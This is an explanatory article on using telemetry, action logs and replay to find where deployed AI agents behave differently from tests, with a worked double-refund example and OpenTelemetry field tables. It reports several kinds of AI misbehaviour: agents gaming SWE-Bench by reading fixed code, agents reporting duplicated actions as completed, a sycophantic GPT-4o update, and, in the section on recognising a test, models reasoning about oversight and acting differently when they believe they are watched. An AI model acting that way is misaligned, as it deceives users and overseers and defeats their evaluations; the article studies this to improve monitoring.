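# Fleet telemetry and replayable action logs: finding where deployed AI agents behave differently from tests

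## What are fleet telemetry, action logs and replay?

Fleet telemetry, action logs and replay are ways to record what AI agents do in real use and study the recordings. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act, for example by running code, calling other services or sending messages. Developers test agents before release, but an agent that behaves well in tests may behave differently once customers use it. A fleet is all the running copies of one system, monitored together, and telemetry is the data those copies automatically send to a central store. An action log records, in order, what an agent received, what it produced, which tools it called and what the tools returned. In a replay, a developer goes through all or part of a recorded run again to see why the agent acted as it did.

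The techniques behind fleet telemetry, action logs and replay are older than AI agents. Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators can reconstruct accidents, and programmers have long debugged software by saving a program's inputs and rerunning the program on them. The central store and most of the vocabulary come from software tracing, which large web companies built to follow a single request across many machines.

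### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. To pay out money or open a file, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and control loop. When the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, the scaffold carries out the request and returns the result. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness", and usage is loose enough that the AI company Hugging Face published a guide, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). The AI developer Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold working together. A fault in an agent's behaviour can therefore come from either.

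Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes one turn of the loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The scaffold assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one accepts, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current folder, and last the user's request. The model outputs its reasoning and a tool call to print the README. The scaffold runs the command, appends the reasoning, the call and the printed file to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model ends the turn by producing a message to the user instead of another call.

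Codex sends the entire history with every request, and each prompt is an exact prefix of the next one. The model's input at any step is therefore a finite list of items that a developer can store and send again later. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list, and the model works from that list from then on. During a run, the model gets information about the outside world only from what the scaffold appends. If a tool returns a misleading answer, or none, the model has to continue from that.

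### A refund paid twice

Suppose an online shop builds a customer-service agent with a refund tool. In a demonstration, a customer complains about a broken lamp. The agent looks up the order, calls the refund tool for $80, receives a confirmation and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The refund tool always responds in the demonstration.

In production the payment service is sometimes slow. One day it pays the $80, but its confirmation arrives too late, and the scaffold appends a timeout error in its place. The agent calls the refund tool again. This time the confirmation arrives on time, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. The customer has received $160. Neither the model nor the scaffold has changed since the demonstration, and the closing message is the same in both runs.

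The agent's mistake is easy to make because a timeout doesn't show what happened to the original call. The call may have failed before it took effect, may still be running, or may have finished without its effect being visible yet (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026, *RetryBench*). A retry completes the task in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents make this mistake. The study ran nine recent models in a sandbox of six simulated services, injected faults such as timeouts, and graded 25,930 runs against a ledger of what the services had actually done. When an action had taken effect and only the acknowledgement was missing, frontier models told to do everything exactly once duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. Weaker models duplicated it in 18%. The shop's agent is in this easier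 position because it could have found the first $80 by checking the order's payments, if it has a tool for that.

When the original request was still in transit, checking found nothing, and even the frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Li proves that no amount of checking can remove this problem. A timed-out request may never execute, or it may execute after a long delay, and the agent sees the same things in both cases until the delayed request executes. To finish the job in the first case, the agent must eventually resend the request. If the delay is long enough, it will also resend in the second case and duplicate the action. An agent that knew the maximum delay could wait it out, but few services document one.

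In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so anyone who judges the shop's agent by its closing messages would miss most of the double payments. The comparison is inexact because the duplicates in Li's sandbox came from actions such as posts, emails and deployments. A repeated refund has no further effect there, but the shop's refund tool lacks that protection.

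### Three levels of record

How much the shop can find out depends on how much it recorded. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source toolkit for collecting telemetry, lists metrics, traces and logs as the forms this data takes. For agents, sorting records by how much detail they contain is more useful, from counts to traces to full content.

Counts are totals over a period, such as errors per hour. *Observability with OpenTelemetry* describes how Anthropic's toolkit for building agents keeps running totals, including tokens (the units of text that a model processes), cost and sessions. On the shop's dashboard, counts would show more timeouts from the refund tool and perhaps slightly more refunds than usual. The share of completed conversations would not change, because the agent ended every conversation with a confirmation. An engineer would probably attribute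 the timeouts to a slow payment service and be right, but the shop would keep losing money.

A trace is the record of one run, and a span is one timed step in it, such as a model call or a tool call. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) uses both words this way and describes how Google follows a web search through possibly thousands of machines. Each span has a name, a start time, an end time and a pointer to the span that caused it, so the spans of one request form a tree. Google collected the spans centrally, in the median case within 15 seconds, and kept the system always on because odd behaviour is often impossible to reproduce later. Agent traces are also trees. In Anthropic's toolkit, one span covers the whole turn and has a child span for each model request and each tool call. If the agent hands work to a second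 agent, that agent's steps nest under the call that started it. OpenTelemetry has begun to standardise the names in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, where a tool call is an "execute_tool" operation.

In the trace of the lamp conversation, an engineer would find two calls to the refund tool, the first of which timed out. This strongly suggests a duplicate refund but doesn't prove it, because the spans don't include the order number or amount by default, and a customer who returns two lamps may be owed two refunds.

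Full content settles that question, because it includes the customer's messages, the arguments of each call, the text that each tool returned and any reasoning the model exposes. Here the engineer would see the same order and the same $80 twice, with the timeout error between them, and possibly reasoning in which the model concluded that the refund had failed. Small details of wording can also matter. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out call that it could safely repeat with the original key, which lets the service recognise a repeat. They also showed it a second, invalid key. The model retried with the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". A trace without content would include neither the key nor the wording that affected the model's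 choice.

Scores, like counts, can hide differences in how agents behave. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated airline help desk on which Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores. The conversations showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper also lists costly actions that pass-or-fail scores conceal, such as agents refunding or charging customers more than double the correct amount.

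Even full content stops at the edge of what the agent received. Nothing in the shop's action log proves that the first refund went through; the log contains a timeout, and the proof is in the payment service's own books. Anthropic draws this line in its guide to evaluations, where the transcript of a run is one thing and the outcome another: a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. (The same guide uses "trace" as another word for the complete transcript, so a reader who meets the term elsewhere should check which depth of record it refers to.)

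Many systems do not keep full content by default. Anthropic's toolkit sends no telemetry until the operator switches it on, and even then it leaves out what the agent reads and writes. Prompts, tool arguments and tool results each need a further setting. OpenTelemetry's conventions also make message content opt-in. In 2010, Sigelman and colleagues similarly recorded the names of calls between machines but not the data inside them, for security and privacy reasons. If a shop turned on telemetry but left the other settings alone, its traces would include the two refund calls but not enough detail to tell whether both were for the lamp.

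### From records to a cause

A developer who wants to know whether an agent behaves differently in deployment can record it the same way in tests and in deployment, compare the records, replay the cases that differ, and find the cause.

Recording the demonstration and production alike means using the same format and level of detail for both. If the shop keeps whole conversations from its tests but only error counts from its customers, it can compare only error counts. Each record also needs a label showing where it came from. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, every span carries the agent's version number and the tag "production".

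To compare tests with deployment, the shop needs something it can measure in both, such as the share of runs in which the agent refunds the same order more than once. Some difference will nearly always appear, partly because a model can respond differently to identical input. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives this variability as one reason to monitor systems after release. A difference can also appear because the test sample is small. Suppose that 3 in 1,000 production runs contain a double refund and that the shop ran its demonstration 20 times. Even if the demonstration had carried the same risk, all 20 runs would have come out clean about 94% of the time (0.997^20). The word "divergence" is best kept for a difference between tests and deployment that is larger than chance explains.

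Replay, the next step, ranges from stepping through the stored run to having a model generate a new continuation from a chosen point. The shop would keep the lamp conversation up to the timeout and have the model continue from there several times, with recorded or simulated answers in place of the payment service so that no money moves. If the agent asks for a second refund in most of the continuations, what happened in the original run was not a chance event.

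To find the cause, the developer changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. If replacing the timeout with the normal confirmation makes the second refund disappear, the timeout triggered it. This test doesn't show whether to repair the model, the scaffold or the tool. Li's experiment varied all three and found that the answer depends on the fault. When an immediate check could reveal what had happened, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates. When it could not, the design of the tool accounted for 81%. The scaffold made little difference in either case.

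The standard fix on the tool's side is an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to an operation and reuses on every retry. *Idempotent requests*, the payment company Stripe's instructions for programmers, explains that the service saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it for any later request with that key, so the retry has no second effect. When every action in Li's sandbox accepted such a key, the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the retry. Where a service doesn't accept keys, the scaffold can check whether an action has already succeeded before it allows a retry, though this still leaves a small window for duplicates, according to *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026). With either fix, the shop's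 demonstration should from then on include a payment tool that completes the payment but returns no response.

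## Why does an agent behave differently in tests and in real use?

An agent's next step depends on the text the scaffold gives the model, on the machines that run the model, and partly on chance. The text or the machines can differ between tests and real use even if the model is unchanged. For instance, the online shop's demonstration never included a payment timeout. Rao and colleagues consider such gaps inherent in testing before release, because a controlled environment leaves out most of the variety of real use.

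### Errors in the test itself

A surprise in deployment may mean that the test score was wrong to begin with. Kirgis and colleagues sort the ways in which a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, can mislead into three kinds:

- Threats to internal validity break the link between the score and the agent's ability. Some agents passed tasks in SWE-Bench, a collection of real programming bugs, by finding the later, repaired code in the project's history. Scores can also be too low: in one cybersecurity test, researchers improved performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages.
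- Threats to external validity break the link between ability and usefulness in practice. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-Bench solutions that passed.
- Threats to safety evaluation arise when an agent completes a task but breaks a rule or does something costly along the way, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't show.

The paper's case study is τ-Bench Airline, the simulated help desk on which customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy. In each of its 50 tasks, a language model plays the customer, and the agent must look up and change bookings in a database while following a written policy. The usual score, pass^5, estimates the share of tasks on which an agent would succeed all five times if it tried five times. This is a strict measure, because an agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts at a task has only a 33% chance of five successes in a row.

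Kirgis and colleagues examined runs by 13 models, looking first for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then read the logs of failed runs together with the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading.

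Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the faulty tasks must therefore have been about 1.6%, so the score nearly doubled because almost no agent could reliably pass the removed tasks. A few of those tasks may have been hard rather than faulty, since low scores were one of the signs the researchers searched for. A team at Amazon separately checked the same benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, and the two teams classified 41 of the 50 tasks the same way. The exact number of faulty tasks is open to argument, but both teams put it at about half.

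The logs also changed which failures to expect in deployment. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press for an exception to the policy. The researchers counted how often each agent gave in and granted an unjustified credit, refund or upgrade, and this exposed the weakness in GPT-4 Turbo that its score had hidden. Thirteen tasks with simulated customers can reveal such a weakness, but they can't reliably predict how often it would cost a real airline money.

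### A different mix of tasks

Real customers may argue more or less often than simulated ones. An agent's failure rate is an average over the kinds of request it receives, so the rate changes with the mix of requests even if the agent handles each kind as before. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly grants 1% of ordinary refund requests and 20% of those from customers who argue. The overall rate is about 2% if 5% of test customers argue, but 6.7% if 30% of real customers do.

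Developers often skew the mix of test prompts on purpose. OpenAI's safety reports, for example, include results on prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that such tests are good for stressing a model but provide little evidence of how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. Misbehaviour rates also change over time. In OpenAI's ChatGPT data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, although OpenAI also adjusted the model's instructions during those weeks, which confounds the comparison.

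In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that results on the stored test sets, which covered areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new version also seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

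The model that OpenAI finished releasing on Friday 25 April flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The update had combined several changes that each seemed beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't establish how much each change contributed.

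The mix of tasks explains part of this failure. OpenAI noted that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. But the A/B test used real conversations, so its mix of tasks should have been about right. Its weakness was that it measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The update was probably just as sycophantic during the A/B test as after the launch, so more realistic tasks alone would not have exposed the problem.

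### Tools and data with real state

A tool, such as a database, a folder of files or a customer's payment history, has state if its answer depends on what happened before. In a test, tools usually start from a clean, known state and respond promptly. In real use, a colleague may have edited the file an hour ago, or a login may have expired. One different answer early in a run can change every later step, and Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. The shop's double refund is an example.

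The same paper offers some evidence of how much the test environment matters. To check OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its production traffic again in their test environment. The model and the prompts were the same, so differences beyond chance had to come from the environment. Those differences accounted for more of the largest forecasting errors than changes in what users asked. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate the answers, which differed from the production version, so the result can't be attributed to tool state alone.

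### Instructions, safeguards and scaffold

The same model can perform quite differently in another scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis in which changing the scaffold raised leading models' results on SWE-Bench by up to 20%. Performance also depends on the resources an agent is allowed to use. In one set of cybersecurity tests, each tenfold increase in tokens, up to 50 million, improved performance by roughly the same amount. A test with a small token budget would underestimate what such an agent can do for a customer or an attacker who pays for a larger one.

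A test may lack safeguards that the agent has in real use. When OpenAI models reached real systems at Hugging Face during an evaluation, they were running without the cybersecurity safeguards, automatic review and system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) that OpenAI uses in production, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026).

More often, a developer tests one version of the scaffold and customers use another. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints about the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to three separate changes, none of which altered the model.

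On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. It had misjudged how much users would mind the loss its tests had shown.

A change on 26 March escaped the tests. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the scaffold was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once, to save time and cost. A bug made it keep discarding reasoning at every later turn. The agent continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits and tool calls, and users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests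 and use by Anthropic staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. It said that users who posted specific, reproducible examples had made the repairs possible. It also decided that more of its staff should use the exact version that customers have.

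Some instructions apply to only a few users, which makes their effects easy to miss. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins. Use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* (2026) reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 66.7% of the mentions but only 2.5% of all responses, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The cause was a training reward for the personality that accidentally favored creature metaphors. A test with default settings would have missed most of the mentions, but not all, because training had also spread the habit to other modes.

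### Longer sessions and users who adapt

Most benchmarks stop an agent after a set time or number of steps. If an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, it will do so in about 2% of 20-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs. This assumes that the risk per step stays constant, but it may well rise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model designed to work alone for long periods, and paused that access after seeing unwanted behaviour that its pre-release tests had missed. The model often kept trying when it met an obstacle, whereas earlier models tended to stop.

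Long sessions also depend on parts of the scaffold that short tests barely use. The bug in Claude Code's handling of old reasoning caused harm only after an hour of idle time. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and OpenAI's Codex team (2025) attributed users' complaints that Codex was getting worse to several smaller problems and shifts in behaviour over time, rather than to a single large fault. New features such as compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter one, had encouraged some of these shifts.

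A fixed list of test prompts can't reproduce how people change their behaviour in response to an agent. A customer who gets a refund by arguing, for example, will probably argue again. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve. A rating of one answer reveals little about the effect of a model agreeing with a user for weeks. The evidence for ordinary chat is mixed, however. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns of conversation instead of one and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates of misbehaviour.

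### Faults in the serving system

A fault in the serving system, the machines and software that run the model, can change an agent's behaviour even when the model, prompt and tools are the same as in the test. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025.

One was a routing error at Anthropic. From 5 August, some short requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The system tended to send follow-up requests to the same server as before, so the errors clustered and affected some users much more than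 others. If the errors had been random, a rate of 0.8% would have affected about 55% of agent runs with 100 model calls.

On 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips caused models to produce tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. Around the same time, new code for selecting tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The bug sometimes eliminated the most probable next token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, but Anthropic had removed the workaround because it believed the new code solved the underlying problem.

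Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and initial releases to small groups did not catch the decline that users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a run with a corrupted step can still pass. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Some users received poor answers while others received normal ones, and the complaints looked like ordinary variation until they became frequent and persistent in late August.

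The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so examples from users were important in isolating the faults. The compiler bug was particularly hard to isolate because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug behaved differently when engineers switched on debugging tools. They eventually isolated it in a short piece of code that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

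Faults like these can mislead an investigator who reruns a saved conversation. If the rerun goes to a healthy server, the answer will probably be normal, and the investigator might attribute the original failure to chance. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run quality checks continuously on its production systems.

### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Training rewards models for behaviour that a grader approves of. A model that has learned to detect signs of grading could behave better when they are present, and a good test result would then reveal little about its behaviour in deployment.

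Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each complete conversation came from a test or from real use. Second, they used a monitor to search the original model's reasoning for metagaming, or thinking about how someone might grade or oversee its actions. Third, they searched for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend. They compared about 300,000 production ChatGPT conversations with two groups of alignment tests and four tests of ability.

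| Source of conversations | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning about oversight | Stated awareness of an alignment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT production | 5.38% | 0.12% | 0.018% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 61.87% | 26.80% |
| Tests for reward hacking (satisfying the grader without doing the task) | 100% | 76.03% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.06% | 0% |
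| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 16.91% | 0% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions and answers) | 98.89% | 0.84% | 0% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 1.46% | 0% |

The separate copy relied mostly on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Many of the production conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. Realistic prompts removed most of the clues. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new answers to real users' conversations, 5.12% were classed as tests, about the same share as in production.

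These figures don't prove that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the tests. The 98.9 to 100% in the first column measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked. On AIME, it recognised nearly every conversation as a test but reasoned about oversight in only 1.46% of them, and a model can reason about oversight without changing what it does.

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found metagaming alongside both good and bad behaviour. They followed OpenAI's o3 through training. In one scenario, the model answers a questionnaire in private and must then give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if its answers seem too power-seeking. As training to improve its abilities progressed, o3 reasoned more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. A model may also misjudge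 what a test rewards. For example, it might recognise an alignment test and conclude that it should follow every instruction, when the test checks whether it will refuse a dangerous one.

Later stages of o3's training had mixed results. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs between the end of that training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another, where a high score would lead to restrictions on the model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether, in the log scenario, the model learned to act well for the right reasons or merely stopped putting its thoughts about oversight into words.

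There is evidence that recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cite earlier experiments in which o3's remarks about being in an alignment test causally affected how often it misbehaved. To show this for another model, a developer would have to add or remove the signs of a test, keep the rest of the task the same, and compare the model's behaviour.

Metagaming also occurs in deployment. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses and 0.01% of conversations in OpenAI's internal use of Codex. These rates aren't comparable because different models produced the two samples. A model that behaves well only because it expects to be watched could still misbehave when it believes nobody is watching, such as when privacy rules make logging seem unlikely.

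## What must an action log record?

A developer can find out why an agent behaves differently in deployment than in tests only if the log records the part of the run where the cause occurred. If the log omits a field, two runs that differed in that field can look identical.

### The fields and why each matters

Every run's log should identify the exact model and scaffold version. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 did not alter the model, so a log with only the model's name would not have helped explain the complaints. The model's name can also be ambiguous. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide by the database company Greptime, gives an example in which a request for "gpt-4o" may return an answer from the dated version "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The log should include both names and the settings that affect the answer, such as reasoning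 effort and randomness.

The log must also record the text of the system prompt, or a version number that identifies an archived copy. Engineers need the text to remove a line and measure the effect, which is how Anthropic's engineers caught the 25-word limit.

An action log must record the model's full input, because the conversation a customer sees leaves out much of it. When a bug made Claude Code discard its older reasoning, the visible conversation stayed complete. Only a record of what the scaffold sent to the model would have shown that the reasoning was missing.

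The model's reasoning, where the provider exposes it, can show whether an agent misunderstood the situation or broke a rule. The refund agent may have taken the timeout as proof of failure, or it may have considered checking the order first and skipped the check. These problems need different fixes. But reasoning text is weaker evidence than the rest of the log, because a model can leave out things that influenced it.

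An action log needs the arguments of each tool call to distinguish one refund from another. It also needs the tool results, which show whether the agent invented a fact or repeated a tool's mistake. When a call fails, the log needs the exact error text the agent received, since "timed out" and "card declined" should lead to different next steps.

Start and end times show how long the agent waited for a tool and how long a session sat idle. Idle time triggered the Claude Code bug. Clocks on different machines can differ by more than the length of a short step, so the log should also include step numbers.

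An action log must also record the agent's permissions, which are easy to forget because they rarely change during a run. A test in which the agent had no access to the refund tool can't show whether it would issue double refunds, and a reader of the log can't discount that test without knowing what the agent was able to do. Codex's prompt includes a note on which folders the agent may write to, so a record of the full input captures the permissions described in the prompt, but not what the system enforced.

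If a person approved an action, the log should include who approved it, when, and exactly what the approval screen displayed. Suppose a shop employee clicked "approve" for an $80 refund and the agent made the refund call more than once. Whether the agent exceeded its authority depends on whether the approval covered one call or every retry.

Finally, the log needs identifiers that link related records: pointers between the spans of an agent and its sub-agents, a session identifier for the run and, for the shop, the order number. If a customer gets a refund on Monday and another for the same order on Tuesday, each conversation looks correct on its own, but the order number links them. AI developers have similar trouble joining their customers' separate requests into sessions.

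Links break most easily where a run crosses from one company's software to another's. Many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). By default, the agent and the tool server produce separate, unconnected traces. Greptime describes how to connect them by sending the trace's identifier with the request, so that the tool server's span can nest under the agent's. This works only if both sides support it.

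### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give standard names to many of these fields, so developers can search different agents' records in the same way. An agent's run becomes an "invoke_agent" span, and each tool call becomes an "execute_tool" span. Details are stored in attributes, which are named values attached to a span. Each attribute has a requirement level. Compliant software must always supply required attributes, and must supply conditionally required ones when a stated condition holds, such as a call ending in an error. It should supply recommended attributes by default, and it supplies opt-in attributes only if the developer asks for them.

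The main attributes had these levels shortly before the conventions moved to a new home in June 2026:

| Level | invoke_agent | execute_tool |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Operation, model provider | Operation |
| Conditionally required | Agent name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; requested model; type of error | Type of error |
| Recommended | Model that responded, randomness settings, token counts, reason for stopping | Tool name, type and description; call identifier |
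| Opt-in | System instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions | Arguments, result |

Neither span has an attribute for permissions or human approval. A developer can add custom ones, but other companies' software won't recognise the names.

Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, recording anything a model reads or writes is opt-in. A trace can therefore comply fully with the conventions and still be impossible to replay, because it need not include the messages to give back to the model. The stated reasons for this default are that content is often large and sensitive, which raises storage costs and regulatory problems, and that companies may want to let fewer people see user data than operational data.

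Even with content recording switched on, the log may differ from the original messages, because the conventions let software filter or shorten them and a developer's own code may alter them before storage, for example to remove names. Tool definitions have a separate setting. A developer who plans to replay runs would do better to store each request exactly as the scaffold sent it.

OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data keep the content in a separate store with its own access controls and put only a reference to it on the span. Its documentation still lists a common format for these references as future work, so each company has had to invent its own.

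The standard is also unfinished. In June 2026 the project moved its generative AI conventions from the main collection to their own repository. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for a company that sells AI infrastructure, the new repository still labels them "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August 2026. Names can still change. Version 1.37, for instance, replaced the attribute "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, software written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep the old names unless a user chooses the new ones, so one fleet can easily contain both. A search for the new name would miss records that use the old one, and a team that tested under one version and deployed under another could mistake the renaming for a change in behaviour.

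The spans exist only if the agent's software produces them. In October 2026 Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its developer platform, in public beta (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). For other agent software, someone must find suitable points to record, match them to the conventions, test the result and maintain it. This takes so much engineering time that the OpenTelemetry project has begun testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work under human review (OpenTelemetry, 2026, *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions*).

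### The refund agent's log

Suppose the online shop had switched on full content before the double refund. The log would open with the model and scaffold versions, the conversation identifier and a permission to refund up to $100 without human approval. The steps would follow, with invented times and order number here:

| Time | Span | Sent (opt-in) | Returned (opt-in) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
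| 14:02:03 | Model call | Complaint about a broken lamp | Call to look up order 5172 | |
| 14:02:06 | execute_tool look_up_order | Order 5172 | Lamp, $80, paid | |
| 14:02:07 | Model call | Order details | Call to refund $80 | |
| 14:02:10 | execute_tool refund | Order 5172, $80 | | timeout |
| 14:02:40 | Model call | Text of the timeout error | Call to refund $80 | |
| 14:02:43 | execute_tool refund | **Order 5172, $80** | Refund confirmed | |
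| 14:02:45 | Model call | Confirmation | Message that the money is on its way | |

The arguments of the second refund call, in bold, match those at 14:02:10, which shows that the call is a repeat. Without the two opt-in columns, the shop couldn't tell this run from one with two legitimate refunds.

The cell at 14:02:10 is empty because OpenTelemetry defines the result attribute only for successful calls. The text that the model read after the timeout, which a replay needs, therefore appears only in the input to the next model call. A team that recorded tool arguments and results but not messages would know that the call timed out, but not how the scaffold described the timeout to the model.

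The log also contains no reply from the payment service about the first refund, so the shop has no receipt number to look up. Besides preventing duplicates, an idempotency key would give the shop something to search for in the payment service's records. The caller creates the key before sending the request, so the key is in the log even if no reply arrives.

### What the software reports and what the machine observes

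All these records come from the agent's own software, which logs each tool call it makes. If a call starts a script, the log contains only one line for it, even though the script may open files, contact other computers and start more programs. Some model providers also encrypt the reasoning they return, so the log records actions without explanations.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records agents from the outside. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and records network traffic and system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. The recording covers the agent and every program it starts, and doesn't rely on the agent to report its own actions.

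In one test, an agent had to find invented entries in a list of academic references. It wrote a few lines of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications. The agent's log lists this as a single action, but the machine's record lists 35 connections to Crossref.

To compare runs, AgentSpy reduces each one to counts of the commands it ran, the files it read or wrote and the hosts (other computers) it contacted. It turns the counts into proportions within each of these categories. For runs a and b, the similarity in a category is the sum of the smaller proportion for each item divided by the sum of the larger:

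similarity = Σ min(pₐ, p_b) / Σ max(pₐ, p_b)

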